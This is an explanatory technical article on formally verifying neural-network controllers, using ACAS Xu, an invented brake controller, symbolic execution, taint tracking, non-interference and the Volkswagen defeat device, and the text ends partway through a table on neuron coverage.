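# Formal analysis of neural-network controllers: what program analysis can and cannot show about their behaviour

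## What is a learned controller, and why is its code unreadable?

A learned controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings into commands for something physical, such as a motor, a valve, a brake or the control surfaces of an aircraft. Engineers don't write its rules but train it, using an optimisation procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the network until its commands look right. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the growing use of such controllers in autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and the regulation of power systems. Formal analysis of a controller means proving which commands it can issue for whole ranges of inputs at once. Program analysis can do this for handwritten control logic, but neural networks are harder to analyse because almost all of their behaviour is determined by the trained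 numbers rather than the program text.

### The control loop

*Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a standard description of how a controller operates. Sensors measure a process and send the values to the controller. The controller computes signals for the actuators, the parts that move or switch something, such as valves, breakers and motors. The actuators and outside disturbances change the process, and the sensors then send new values. Control engineers call the physical system in this loop the plant, whether it is a chemical reactor or a car.

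*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the record of a yearly competition between verification tools, includes a cruise-control example. Every tenth of a second, a small network receives five numbers: the driver's set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds. It returns one number, the commanded acceleration. If x is the input and u is the output, the whole controller is a function u = π(x), and the plant turns each u into the next x.

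### How training produces a controller: the case of ACAS Xu

The field's standard test case is a set of networks for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding with other traffic. Its designers first computed a table that scores five possible advisories in each situation. They modelled encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which every action has uncertain consequences and a penalty, and used dynamic programming to compute the scores. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. If the aircraft follows advisories automatically, the advisory is the actuator command.

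Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the table was too big for older certified avionics, which required less than 120 megabytes. Even after heavy thinning, it covered 120 million situations and took up more than 2 gigabytes. So they trained a network to imitate it. The weights start out random. The training program takes a batch of situations, compares the network's five scores with the table's, and combines the differences into a single number, the loss. It then calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, moves all of them a small step, and takes the next batch. Training took four days and 1,200 passes over the table, and the resulting network took up 2.4 megabytes.

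The best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny numerical error can change which turn the network advises. A network trained with ordinary squared-error loss matched the table's turning advisories only 72 to 74 percent of the time. Julian and colleagues added a penalty for underrating the table's best advisory or overrating one of the others, which raised the figure to between 90 and 94 percent.

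One large network took 50 times as long to evaluate as the table lookup, so they split the job among 45 small ones, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the paper that made these networks a benchmark, describes the version that researchers still use. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle towards it, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each has five outputs, one score per advisory, and the controller selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network also has six layers of 50 units between its inputs and outputs, 300 units in all. In the paper by Julian and colleagues, the controller selects the highest score instead, and the layers are slightly narrower.

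The ACAS Xu networks are still prototypes. Certified lookup tables hold the logic used in operation, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026). *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes HCAS and VCAS, two open-source relatives of the networks, as proofs of concept too, and says that a wrong advisory could turn an aircraft towards the intruder. The networks are still used as a benchmark, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 186 ACAS Xu problems among that year's tests. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, which is small for the competition, where the largest has 138 million. Deployed policies can be larger than verifiers can handle.

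A learned controller need not imitate a table. In another benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a simple model of a car, the teacher was a model predictive controller, an algorithm that repeatedly searches for the best commands over a short period ahead. In reinforcement learning, the training program has no teacher, so it tries out commands and adjusts the weights to favour those that earn a higher reward. All of these methods produce a file of numbers.

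### The formula, and a brake controller small enough to check by hand

What the file feeds is a short piece of arithmetic. Write V₁ for the list of inputs. Each later layer i has a table of weights Wᵢ and a list of offsets Bᵢ, called biases, and Katz and colleagues give its values as

Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds its bias, and replaces a negative result with zero (the ReLU). The final layer normally omits the ReLU so that a score or command can be negative. The ReLUs let the network represent nonlinear functions, since without them all the layers would reduce to one linear formula. Each unit with a ReLU is either on, passing its positive sum through, or off, outputting zero.

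An invented brake controller shows the whole mechanism. Its inputs are the gap d to the car ahead, from 0 to 10, the closing speed v, from 0 to 10, and the cabin temperature t, from 0 to 50. It has one hidden layer of four units:

- h1 = ReLU(v − d + 2)
- h2 = ReLU(v − d − 2)
- h3 = ReLU(t − 40)
- h4 = ReLU(t − b)

The braking command is u = h1 − h2 − 4h3 + 4h4, and a negative u means no braking.

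The first two units form a ramp. Their difference is 0 while v is at least 2 below d, rises as the closing speed grows relative to the gap, and levels off at 4. The other two units respond only to temperature, and their effect depends on b. If b is 40, h3 and h4 always cancel, so temperature doesn't affect braking. If b is 41, h4 switches on one degree later than h3. Braking then weakens between 40 and 41 degrees. From 41 degrees upwards, the two terms together subtract 4, the ramp's maximum, so the brakes stay off however close the car ahead is.

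For a gap of 3 and a closing speed of 8, where h1 = 7 and h2 = 3, the numbers are:

| Temperature t | h3 | h4 if b = 40 | u if b = 40 | h4 if b = 41 | u if b = 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 40.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 45 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A sensible safety rule for this controller is that if v is at least 6 and d is at most 5, then u is at least 3. The version with b = 40 satisfies this rule, though at v = 6 and d = 5, u is exactly 3, the minimum allowed. The version with b = 41 breaks the rule on any warm enough day. Each version consists of 21 numbers, counting the zeros, and only one of them differs between the two.

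### Why reviewing the program does not help

Here is the program that runs the brake controller, in outline:

```
x = read_sensors()
for i in 1 .. number_of_hidden_layers:
    x = max(0, W[i] * x + B[i])
u = W[last] * x + B[last]
send_to_actuator(u)
```

The program text is the same for the controller that brakes and the one that does not. A reviewer can usefully confirm that the loop ends and that the array sizes match, but the results will be identical for both. The same problem arises outside toy examples. To time the ACAS Xu networks, Boniol and colleagues used a single C++ program that loads whichever weight file is needed, so the same code runs all 45 networks and would also run a badly trained one. When they instead converted the exact lookup tables into explicit branches, the result was about 1.5 million lines of C. That much code is tedious for a person to read, but it contains the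 decisions in a form that another program can analyse.

A reviewer can understand the brake controller by reading its weights, because there are only 21 numbers and they were picked by hand to be legible. Katz and colleagues consider manual reasoning about large trained networks impossible. Size is part of the difficulty (the 45 networks hold roughly 600,000 numbers between them), but an experiment by Julian and colleagues suggests that it is not the main part. They set the weakest connections in their single large network to zero, a few at a time, retraining as they went. The advisories had hardly changed when 40 percent of the connections were gone, but had changed drastically by 80 percent. The changes appeared sporadically across the whole range of encounters, as one would expect when a weight in an early layer can affect every value after it, and there is no separate block of weights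 for left turns that an inspector could look up.

Testing is the other natural way to check a network, but an average over mostly uneventful states can hide large disagreements with the table in states where the system needs to act. In 10 million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues' final networks had a slightly lower rate of near mid-air collisions than the table they imitate (1.451 against 1.472 per 10,000). Boniol and colleagues compared five of the benchmark networks with the tables state by state. The networks agreed in 92 to 98.5 percent of the states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of those where it advises a turn. Part of the mismatch may come from a change of table rather than poor training, because the tables in that comparison have about 90 million states for each previous advisory and so cannot be the 120-million-state table of 2018.

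### What a proof has to be about

Verification starts from inputs and outputs, because neither the program text nor the individual weights are a suitable object of study. A safety-relevant behaviour is a set of inputs together with the actuator commands the controller produces on them. "For every v of at least 6, d of at most 5 and t of at least 41, the command is 0 or less" describes one such behaviour of the faulty brake controller. A specification fixes a set of inputs (the pre-condition) and the outputs allowed on that set (the post-condition). The braking rule has this form, as does one of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for ACAS Xu, which requires that the networks never give "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

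A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries either to prove that the specification holds or to find a counterexample, an input that violates it. It is *sound* if it never accepts a false property, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Safety depends on soundness, and the competition scoring rules that Kaulen and colleagues report reflect this: a correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs and can then report that a property holds, but its developer labels that answer unsound. Completeness is less useful in practice than it sounds, because a complete verifier can still run out of time before it proves anything. The competition allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem.

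Many sound verifiers work with an *over-approximation* instead of computing a network's exact outputs. This is a set that contains every possible behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones. Under the conditions of the braking rule, the sound version of the brake controller produces commands between 3 and 4. The interval from 2 to 6 is an over-approximation of that range. It is enough to prove that u never falls below 1, but not that u is at least 3, although this is true, because the interval includes values such as 2.5 that the controller never produces. A verifier using an over-approximation can therefore raise a false alarm, but it cannot miss a real violation because the set includes everything the controller can do.

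All the properties so far are *open loop*, meaning they concern the network alone, for one pass from input to output. A *closed-loop* analysis joins the network to the plant and examines which states the plant can ever reach. If f describes how the plant moves from one moment to the next, the combined system is xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)), applied repeatedly. VNN-COMP tests open-loop claims and ARCH-COMP closed-loop ones. A braking command of 3 satisfies the rule above, but whether the car stops in time depends on its weight and on the road. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed every advisory instantly and that the intruder flew in a straight line. They still found near mid-air collisions, including one in which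 the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network's advisory turned it back.

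## How are controllers written by hand analysed?

Two techniques for analysing ordinary programs apply to controllers written by hand. Symbolic execution lists the commands a program can issue and the conditions under which it issues each one. Information-flow tracking shows which inputs can influence which outputs.

### Listing every command of a brake routine

A programmer could reproduce the sound brake controller from the previous section, the version with b = 40, in ten lines of code:

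```
1   d = read_gap()                  # 0 to 10
2   v = read_closing_speed()        # 0 to 10
3   t = read_cabin_temperature()    # 0 to 50
4   u = 0
5   s = v - d + 2
6   if s > 0:
7       u = s
8   if u > 4:
9       u = 4
10  send_to_brake(u)
```

The routine starts with no braking, switches to the ramp value s if s is positive, and caps the result at 4. It reads the temperature but does not use it. It sends the same command as the network for every input.

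A test run with d = 3 and v = 8 shows what happens for those two numbers only. In symbolic execution, a tool runs the program on unknowns instead. As *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2018) explains, the tool keeps track of the next statement, a store that gives each variable as a formula over the unknowns, and the constraints that the unknowns must satisfy for the program to have got this far. On the brake routine it works as follows:

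1. After line 5, the store holds u = 0 and s = v − d + 2. The only constraints are the sensor ranges.
2. Line 6 could go either way, so the tool splits the run in two. One copy adds the constraint v − d + 2 > 0 and sets u to v − d + 2. The other adds v − d + 2 ≤ 0 and leaves u at 0.
3. Line 8 splits each copy again. In the first copy, "u > 4" turns into v − d + 2 > 4. In the second, it turns into 0 > 4.
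4. The tool hands the constraints of each path, its path condition, to a solver. This is a program that either finds numbers satisfying all the constraints or proves that none exist. It finds numbers for three of the four paths. No input can make 0 greater than 4, so the tool drops the fourth.

| Line 6 | Line 8 | Path condition | Command | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | v − d + 2 ≤ 0 | u = 0 | d = 9, v = 1 |
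| yes | no | 0 < v − d + 2 ≤ 4 | u = v − d + 2 | d = 5, v = 5 |
| yes | yes | v − d + 2 > 4 | u = 4 | d = 3, v = 8 |
| no | yes | v − d + 2 ≤ 0 and 0 > 4 | impossible | none |

The three feasible rows cover every input, so the table lists everything the routine can do to the brakes. An analyst can prove the braking rule (if v is at least 6 and d is at most 5, then u is at least 3) one row at a time. Under those conditions, v − d + 2 is at least 3. This rules out the first row and makes the command at least 3 in the second. In the third row, the command is always 4.

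Larger programs are harder to analyse because each additional if-statement can double the number of paths. Twenty in a row can produce about a million paths, and a loop whose length depends on an input can produce infinitely many. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, symbolic execution originated in two 1976 publications, by Lori Clarke and James King, but its practical use began in 2005, with modern solvers and heuristics that limit the growth in paths.

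### Following a sensor reading to the brakes

Taint tracking, the most common form of information-flow tracking, is narrower in scope. It attaches a label to each input and passes the labels on as the program computes. In *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships*, Hough and Bell (2021) distinguish explicit flows, in which an assignment or calculation passes a value on directly, from implicit flows, in which the value only determines what the program does next, for example by deciding a branch.

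Suppose the gap is labelled D, the closing speed V and the temperature T. Line 5 gives s the labels D and V, and line 7 copies them to u. With d = 5 and v = 5, the brakes receive a command of 2 with the correct labels. With d = 3 and v = 8, line 9 overwrites u with the constant 4. No sensor value goes into that constant, so a tracker that follows only explicit flows removes the labels. Full braking then wrongly appears to be independent of the gap and the closing speed.

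A tracker can fix this by labelling everything the program writes inside a branch with the labels of the branch's condition. It still misses some dependencies if it follows only one run at a time. With d = 9 and v = 1, the program skips both branches, so there is no assignment to label, even though the command is 0 because of the gap and the speed. A static tracker analyses the program text without running it, so it can account for both sides of each branch. Hough and Bell accept that dynamic tracking, which observes runs, cannot prove anything about runs it hasn't observed.

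Now suppose somebody inserts two lines before line 10:

```
if t >= 41:
    u = 0
```

On a warm day the brakes stay off, as they did with the faulty network. An explicit-flow tracker misses the influence of temperature because the 0 is a constant. Symbolic execution reveals it, since each of the three feasible paths splits on t ≥ 41 and the table gains rows in which a hot cabin releases the brakes.

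### Non-interference

The two inserted lines violate a property called non-interference, which holds if changing a given input can never change a given output. For the brake command and the temperature, it requires

π(d, v, t) = π(d, v, t′) for all d, v, t and t′.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced non-interference in 1982 for computers that several groups of users share. It requires that the actions of one group have no effect on what another group sees. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, restate the definition for systems that receive a sequence of inputs. If two sequences differ only in the protected inputs, the outputs that other users see must be identical. They also prove that a system violates non-interference exactly when the protected input can have a causal effect on the output while the other inputs stay fixed.

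Non-interference compares two runs, so a single pair of runs can refute it. With the extra lines, a gap of 3 and a closing speed of 8 produce a command of 4 at 20 degrees but 0 at 45 degrees. A proof has to cover all such pairs. The original ten lines satisfy the property for temperature because t does not appear after line 3.

A program can pass an explicit-flow check and still leak a secret. *Explicit Secrecy*, by Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, gives the example of a program that outputs 1 if a secret h is zero and 2 otherwise, which passes the check but reveals whether h is zero. The check can also flag a program that leaks nothing. A program that outputs h if h is zero, and 0 otherwise, always outputs 0 and so satisfies non-interference, but a taint tracker would report a flow from h. Schoepe and colleagues think taint tracking is practical enough to justify its unsoundness, though they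 warn that the unsoundness matters most for malicious code, whose author can choose which kind of flow to use.

Controllers need some interference, because the brakes must respond to the gap. Avionics engineers met a related problem when they began to run several aircraft functions on shared hardware. Di Vito (1999), in *A Model of Cooperative Noninterference for Integrated Modular Avionics*, points out that these functions routinely cooperate, so strict separation is impossible. His model allows controlled communication between them and is meant to show that they do not influence each other in any other way.

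### Too many labels or too few

Following branches makes taint tracking more complete, but most tools don't do it because they would label almost everything. Hough and Bell cite Penumbra, a debugging tool meant to identify the inputs responsible for a program failure. When it followed branches, it marked nearly all of one application's roughly 15 million inputs as relevant. This error is called over-tainting, and the opposite error, missing a real influence, is called under-tainting.

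Conflux is an intermediate method that shortens the stretch of code over which a branch passes on its labels. It follows only branches that test for equality, and it ignores some flows inside loops. The evaluation measured errors on 48 tests in which Java methods encode or decode text, because the right answer was known for these programs. For example, when a method turns "@" into "%40", all three output characters should carry the label of the "@" and no other. The comparison included an earlier method that also follows only equality tests, and the score combined missed and false labels.

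| What the tracker follows | Tests with missed labels | Tests with false labels | Tests with the best score, including ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit flows only | 40 | 0 | 23 |
| Explicit flows and all branches | 0 | 45 | 3 |
| Explicit flows and equality tests | 9 | 28 | 21 |
| Conflux | 18 | 2 | 43 |

In one test that prepares text for a web page, the explicit-only tracker found none of the 36 correct labels. The tracker that follows every branch found all 36 but added 252 false ones, while Conflux found only the 36 correct labels. As Hough and Bell lengthened the inputs in these tests from eight elements to 1,024, the score for following every branch fell to zero in 45 of the 48 tests.

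Conflux's success would not carry over easily to a controller. It misses labels in some of the encoding tests because the programs use range checks on characters rather than equality tests. Range checks are common in control code. Conflux would ignore both conditions in the brake routine and the inserted condition t ≥ 41. Hough and Bell also exclude programs written to evade analysis, so deliberately hidden behaviour is outside the method's scope.

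### Industrial controllers and flight software

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are the computers that run pumps, valves and conveyor belts in industrial plants. A PLC runs its program once per cycle of the control loop, so a symbolic-execution tool can treat each cycle as a short program. *A Trusted Safety Verifier for Process Controller Code* (McLaughlin, Zonouz and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that does this on a Raspberry Pi placed in front of the PLC. The tool intercepts new control code, translates it into a simpler language and executes it symbolically. It checks the possible sequences of cycles against safety rules, merging states whose differences don't affect those rules. If it finds a violation, it blocks the code and gives the operators an example of the violation. Checks took less than three minutes on average and less than six in the worst case.

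Some PLCs run several tasks that can interrupt one another, so their behaviour depends on the order of events as well as the path taken through each task. *Symbolic Execution of Programmable Logic Controller Code* (Guo, Wu and Wang, 2017) presents SymPLC, which translates PLC programs into C and generates test inputs that cover both the paths and the orders. On programs with several tasks, its rules for skipping redundant orders outperformed the leading general technique by a factor of more than 100.

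Physical timing is harder to determine from the code. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automated Safety Vetting of PLC Code in Real-World Plants*, argue that symbolic execution fails on real plants because the control programs react to events and depend on how long machines take to move. Their tool, VetPLC, extracts the causal links between events from the code and learns the delays from data recorded on physical testbeds. They evaluated it on ten scenarios from two industrial settings. The delays are only as reliable as the recordings, so they provide a weaker basis for conclusions than a proof about all inputs.

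Another option for large programs is *abstract interpretation*, in which a tool runs the program on over-approximations, such as a range for each variable, without separating the paths. In the brake routine, d and v each lie between 0 and 10, so s lies between −8 and 12. After line 7, u lies between 0 and 12, and after line 9 between 0 and 4. If the tool starts with v between 6 and 10 and d between 0 and 5, s lies between 3 and 12 and u ends up between 3 and 4, which proves the braking rule in a single pass.

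Astrée, an abstract-interpretation tool that Patrick Cousot and colleagues developed in Paris, uses much more refined versions of such ranges. In 2003 it analysed the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of C, in 1 hour and 20 minutes on a desktop computer. It proved that the program contains no run-time errors, such as division by zero or arithmetic overflow. The proof doesn't show that the software sends the right commands to the control surfaces. Proving that would require a specification of what the aircraft should do.

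### The Volkswagen defeat device

Engine firmware provides a real case of a controller whose hidden behaviour affected its actuators. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the Volkswagen Group of circumventing emissions controls. The engine control units in its diesel cars contained a defeat device, code that recognised an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls properly only during the test.

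*A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate* (2015) gives a first-hand account of finding one of these switches. The code came from a similar Bosch control unit, bought on eBay for about 150 euros. The actuator command affected was the dose of AdBlue, a fluid that reduces nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. The dose was acceptable while the car followed the standard European test cycle and dropped as soon as the car left it. Anyone measuring the dose could have observed this, but the code also revealed the path responsible, the exact conditions for the switch, and why the dosing ran in a "non-default" mode by default.

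Contag and colleagues then automated the search with a static-analysis tool called CurveDiff. *How they did it* (2017), a summary of their study, reports that the tool let them follow the evolution of the devices over eight years, and that they found a defeat device in Fiat Chrysler cars as well. CurveDiff processed 963 firmware images and completed the analysis for 924 of them. According to *How they did it*, 406 contained a defeat device, and 333 of those had at least one active test profile. In at least 268, recognising a test affected exhaust-gas recirculation, which feeds exhaust back into the engine to reduce nitrogen oxides. Firmware released in December 2014 for the Passat added a check of the steering wheel's angle, which helps identify a test because a car on a test stand does not turn corners.

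A reviewer who relied on names would have missed the device. The code was labelled "acoustic condition", as if it controlled engine noise, according to a news release from UC San Diego, whose researchers took part in the study. The code had room for up to ten profiles of possible tests. The conditions it checked still revealed its purpose, because they had to be accurate for the device to work.

However, Contag and colleagues designed their tool to recognise defeat devices of a known form and confirm what they did, so finding no match in the other 518 images does not prove that they contain no defeat device. To rule out every such behaviour, an analyst would need a specification and a sound verifier able to check the whole firmware against it. The specification might say, for instance, that the AdBlue dose may depend on engine conditions but not on whether the car is following a test cycle.

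### How far current software verifiers get

General-purpose verifiers still fail on a large share of ordinary programs. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports the results of SV-COMP 2026, the largest comparison of such tools, with 36,402 tasks on C programs. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. In the category closest to the braking rule, the tools had to decide whether a program can ever reach a specified error point. The winner, CPAchecker, solved 8,053 of 14,375 tasks, or 56 percent.

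Results vary a good deal with the kind of property. Symbiotic, a tool built around symbolic execution, solved 92 percent of the memory-safety tasks. In the category of tasks drawn from real software systems, such as Linux device drivers, the winning tool solved 44 percent.

Even strong verifiers make mistakes. The competition subtracts 32 points for a wrong proof and 16 for a false alarm, and awards 2 for a correct proof. The overall winner, UAutomizer, still produced 3 wrong proofs and 7 false alarms alongside 16,550 solved tasks. A bug in a tool can make its results wrong even when the underlying method is sound. For many tasks the competition therefore requires a witness, a record of the reasoning that a separate program can check.

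Programmers write control code in a form that suits analysis. Usually only a few branches affect any one command, so a tool can list them or summarise them with ranges. Each branch has a purpose, such as capping the braking force or recognising an emissions test. The variables stand for physical quantities such as distance, temperature and steering angle, so an engineer who sees t ≥ 41 in a condition for releasing the brakes knows that something is wrong. Engineers can also translate a neural network into if-statements, one for each ReLU, but nobody chose the resulting conditions for a purpose, and most of them compare a weighted sum of other weighted sums with zero.

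## What does symbolic execution yield on a neural network?

Symbolic execution works on a neural network after the network is translated into a program with branches. It yields a list of cases, one for each path through the program, with an exact formula for the controller's command in each case. The list can be complete for a very small network. For larger networks, researchers follow one path at a time or use the paths to generate tests.

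### From ReLUs to if-statements

In the short loop that runs every network, the max function hides each unit's choice between on and off. The translation writes the weights into the program text and replaces every ReLU with an if-statement. Schlüter and Nolte (2022), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, give rules for doing this to any network whose non-linear steps consist of straight pieces, as the ReLU does. For the faulty brake controller, the version with b = 41, the result is:

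```
1   s1 = v - d + 2
2   if s1 > 0: h1 = s1  else: h1 = 0
3   s2 = v - d - 2
4   if s2 > 0: h2 = s2  else: h2 = 0
5   s3 = t - 40
6   if s3 > 0: h3 = s3  else: h3 = 0
7   s4 = t - 41
8   if s4 > 0: h4 = s4  else: h4 = 0
9   u = h1 - h2 - 4*h3 + 4*h4
```

The program has no loops and contains only weighted sums and comparisons with zero. The sound controller has 40 instead of 41 on line 7, so the two programs no longer look the same.

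A path through this program is a choice of branch at each of the four if-statements. It corresponds to an *activation pattern*, the record of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Here is the path on which h1, h2 and h3 are on and h4 is off:

1. On line 2, the tool adds the condition v − d + 2 > 0 and stores h1 = v − d + 2.
2. On line 4, it adds v − d − 2 > 0 and stores h2 = v − d − 2.
3. On line 6, it adds t − 40 > 0 and stores h3 = t − 40.
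4. On line 8, it takes the other branch, adds t − 41 ≤ 0 and stores h4 = 0.
5. On line 9, it substitutes these formulas and gets u = (v − d + 2) − (v − d − 2) − 4(t − 40) + 0 = 164 − 4t.

The path condition consists of four linear inequalities, which simplify to v > d + 2 and 40 < t ≤ 41. The inputs that satisfy them form a *linear region*, a set on which the whole network computes a single linear formula. In this region the braking command does not depend on the gap or the closing speed, and it falls from 4 to 0 as the cabin warms by one degree.

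To check the braking rule on this path, the tool adds the rule's conditions (v ≥ 6 and d ≤ 5) and the negation of its conclusion (u < 3). Since u = 164 − 4t, u < 3 means t > 40.25. The solver can return d = 3, v = 8 and t = 40.5, which gives a command of 2 and violates the rule.

Some activation patterns are impossible. If h1 is off and h2 is on, v − d must be at most −2 and also greater than 2, so the solver rejects all four patterns that contain this combination. It also rejects every pattern with h3 off and h4 on, which would need a temperature of at most 40 and also above 41. Nine of the 16 patterns remain. *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (2025) gives a similar example, in which one pattern would require the second input to exceed the first by at most 0.5 and also by at least 1.

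Extra layers don't make the formulas on a path any more complicated. If one layer computes W₁x + B₁ and the next applies W₂ and B₂ to the result, then

W₂(W₁x + B₁) + B₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂B₁ + B₂),

which is again a table of weights and a list of offsets. Where a unit is off, the tool sets its row to zero before moving on. It therefore never has to store more than one linear formula for each unit in the current layer, however deep the network is.

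### Exact cases that nobody chose

Schlüter and Nolte arrange the paths in a decision tree and state a theorem that the tree gives the same output as the network for every input. Popular explanation methods do not guarantee this. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one input, and that model can be wrong for inputs farther away.

However, the cases in the tree need not match the distinctions an engineer would draw. The sound brake controller has six feasible paths, whereas the handwritten routine that sends the same commands has three. The network's paths split at 40 degrees because h3 and h4 switch on there, but the formula for u is the same on both sides. Every path condition therefore includes temperature, even though temperature does not affect u.

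A second hidden layer makes the conditions harder to interpret. Schlüter and Nolte's running example has two inputs, here called p and q, then a layer of four units and a layer of three. One unit in the second layer compares the sum of the four earlier values with 2. What this means for the inputs depends on which earlier units are on:

| First-layer values that are on | The second-layer unit is on if |
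|---|---|
| p + 2q and p − 2q | p ≥ 1 |
| p + 2q and −p + 2q | q ≥ 0.5 |
| p − 2q and −p − 2q | q ≤ −0.5 |
| −p − 2q and −p + 2q | p ≤ −1 |

So the same if-statement tests four different conditions. An engineer could still work out that this unit is on outside a rectangle around the origin, but the weights in this example are small whole numbers. In an ACAS Xu network, the condition for a unit in the sixth layer depends on the states of up to 250 earlier units.

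A solver can check the cases whether or not they are meaningful. It can check the braking rule on 164 − 4t as easily as on a formula that somebody wrote on purpose.

### DeepCheck: one path at a time

*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced this kind of translation with a tool called DeepCheck and tried it on an image classifier. The network receives a handwritten digit as 784 pixel values, passes them through four layers of ten units and outputs the digit with the highest score. Its accuracy is 92 percent.

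DeepCheck follows only the path that a given image takes. As it runs the image through the program, it records how much each unit's value depends on each of the 784 pixels. This gives an exact linear formula for every digit's score on that path. DeepCheck then multiplies each pixel's coefficient by the pixel's value to rank the pixels by their contribution to the decision, which requires no solver.

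The tool then looks for single pixels that can change the network's answer. It treats one pixel as an unknown and holds the other 783 fixed. It gives Z3, a widely used solver, three sets of constraints: the pixel stays within its legal range, every ReLU stays on or off as before, and a different digit gets the highest score. In an image of a 3, Z3 finds a solution for exactly one pixel, and turning that pixel black changes the network's classification to 8. The pixel was 21st in the ranking, whereas a scan from the top-left corner reached it on the 346th attempt.

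Gopinath and colleagues also tried changing two pixels at a time, testing all 741 pairs of the 39 highest-ranked pixels. Of these pairs, 93 change the label, and 55 of those 93 don't include the pixel from the single-pixel search. On ten images, one for each digit, the number of successful pairs ranged from 48 to 651.

Each result is exact, but only for its path. When the solver finds no solution for a pair, other values of the same two pixels might still change the label by switching a ReLU on or off. The 741 pairs are also a small fraction of the 306,936 in the image. DeepCheck is therefore good at finding faults near a known input, but it can't show that none exist.

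Even this narrow search is computationally demanding. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that building the path condition for a single path can take considerable time, and that a path condition with just one unknown can be difficult for a modern solver to handle. The constraints are simple, but a direct translation writes them as very long expressions. DeepCheck keeps them short by recording the coefficients during the run. A controller with five inputs needs far fewer coefficients than an image classifier, so an analyst can treat all of its inputs as unknowns at once, and the main obstacle is then the number of paths.

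Checking one activation pattern means solving linear inequalities, for which fast methods exist. Finding the pattern that contains a violation can be much harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows this by turning satisfiability problems, which ask whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, into ReLU networks with a safety property to check. The construction uses the condition x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0. Between 0 and 1, only the two end points satisfy it, so a continuous input has to behave like a true-or-false value. The paper contributes 96 such networks as benchmarks. A fast method for verifying all ReLU networks would therefore also solve all satisfiability problems quickly, and no such method is known.

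### Concolic testing

*Concolic* testing, a blend of "concrete" and "symbolic", uses path conditions to choose the next test. Suppose the first test of the faulty brake controller is d = 3, v = 8 and t = 20. The command is 4, which is correct, and the run takes the path with h1 and h2 on and h3 and h4 off. The tool reverses the last condition, t ≤ 41, and keeps the others. The solver finds no input, because the path also requires t ≤ 40. The tool then moves back one step and reverses t ≤ 40 instead, and the solver can return t = 40.5 with the same gap and speed. The second run gives a command of 2, and a tester who has written down the braking rule will notice the fault.

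Sun, Wu and colleagues built DeepConcolic, the first concolic tester for neural networks (*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). They considered it intractable to cover every activation pattern of a realistic network, so their tool works from a list of coverage requirements, such as "at least one test turns this unit on". It picks an unmet requirement, finds the existing test that comes closest to meeting it, and solves for a new input that meets it. It can start from a single input. A separate check then searches the finished set of tests for adversarial examples, which are pairs of very similar inputs that the network labels differently.

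More recent work focuses on choosing which path to try next. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (2025) extends the method to transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Its tester builds on PyCT, which runs ordinary Python code on values that carry symbolic formulas. Many comparisons inside a network have little effect on its final decision, so the tester scores unexplored branches by their influence and uses the scores to choose which to solve next. This makes the search more selective, but the tester is still searching for counterexamples within a time limit.

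### Does neuron coverage predict faults?

Software testers often decide when to stop by measuring coverage, such as the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) traces the equivalent for neural networks to a 2017 tool called DeepXplore. The tool measures neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test pushes above a chosen threshold. Later criteria are based on sections of each unit's range of values, or on unusually high and low values. Sun and colleagues treated coverage as a proxy for confidence in a network's safety.

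The brake controller shows how weak this proxy can be. With a threshold of zero, two tests give the faulty version full neuron coverage:

| Test | Units on | Command | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 3, v = 8, t = 20 | h1, h2 | 4 (full braking) | yes |
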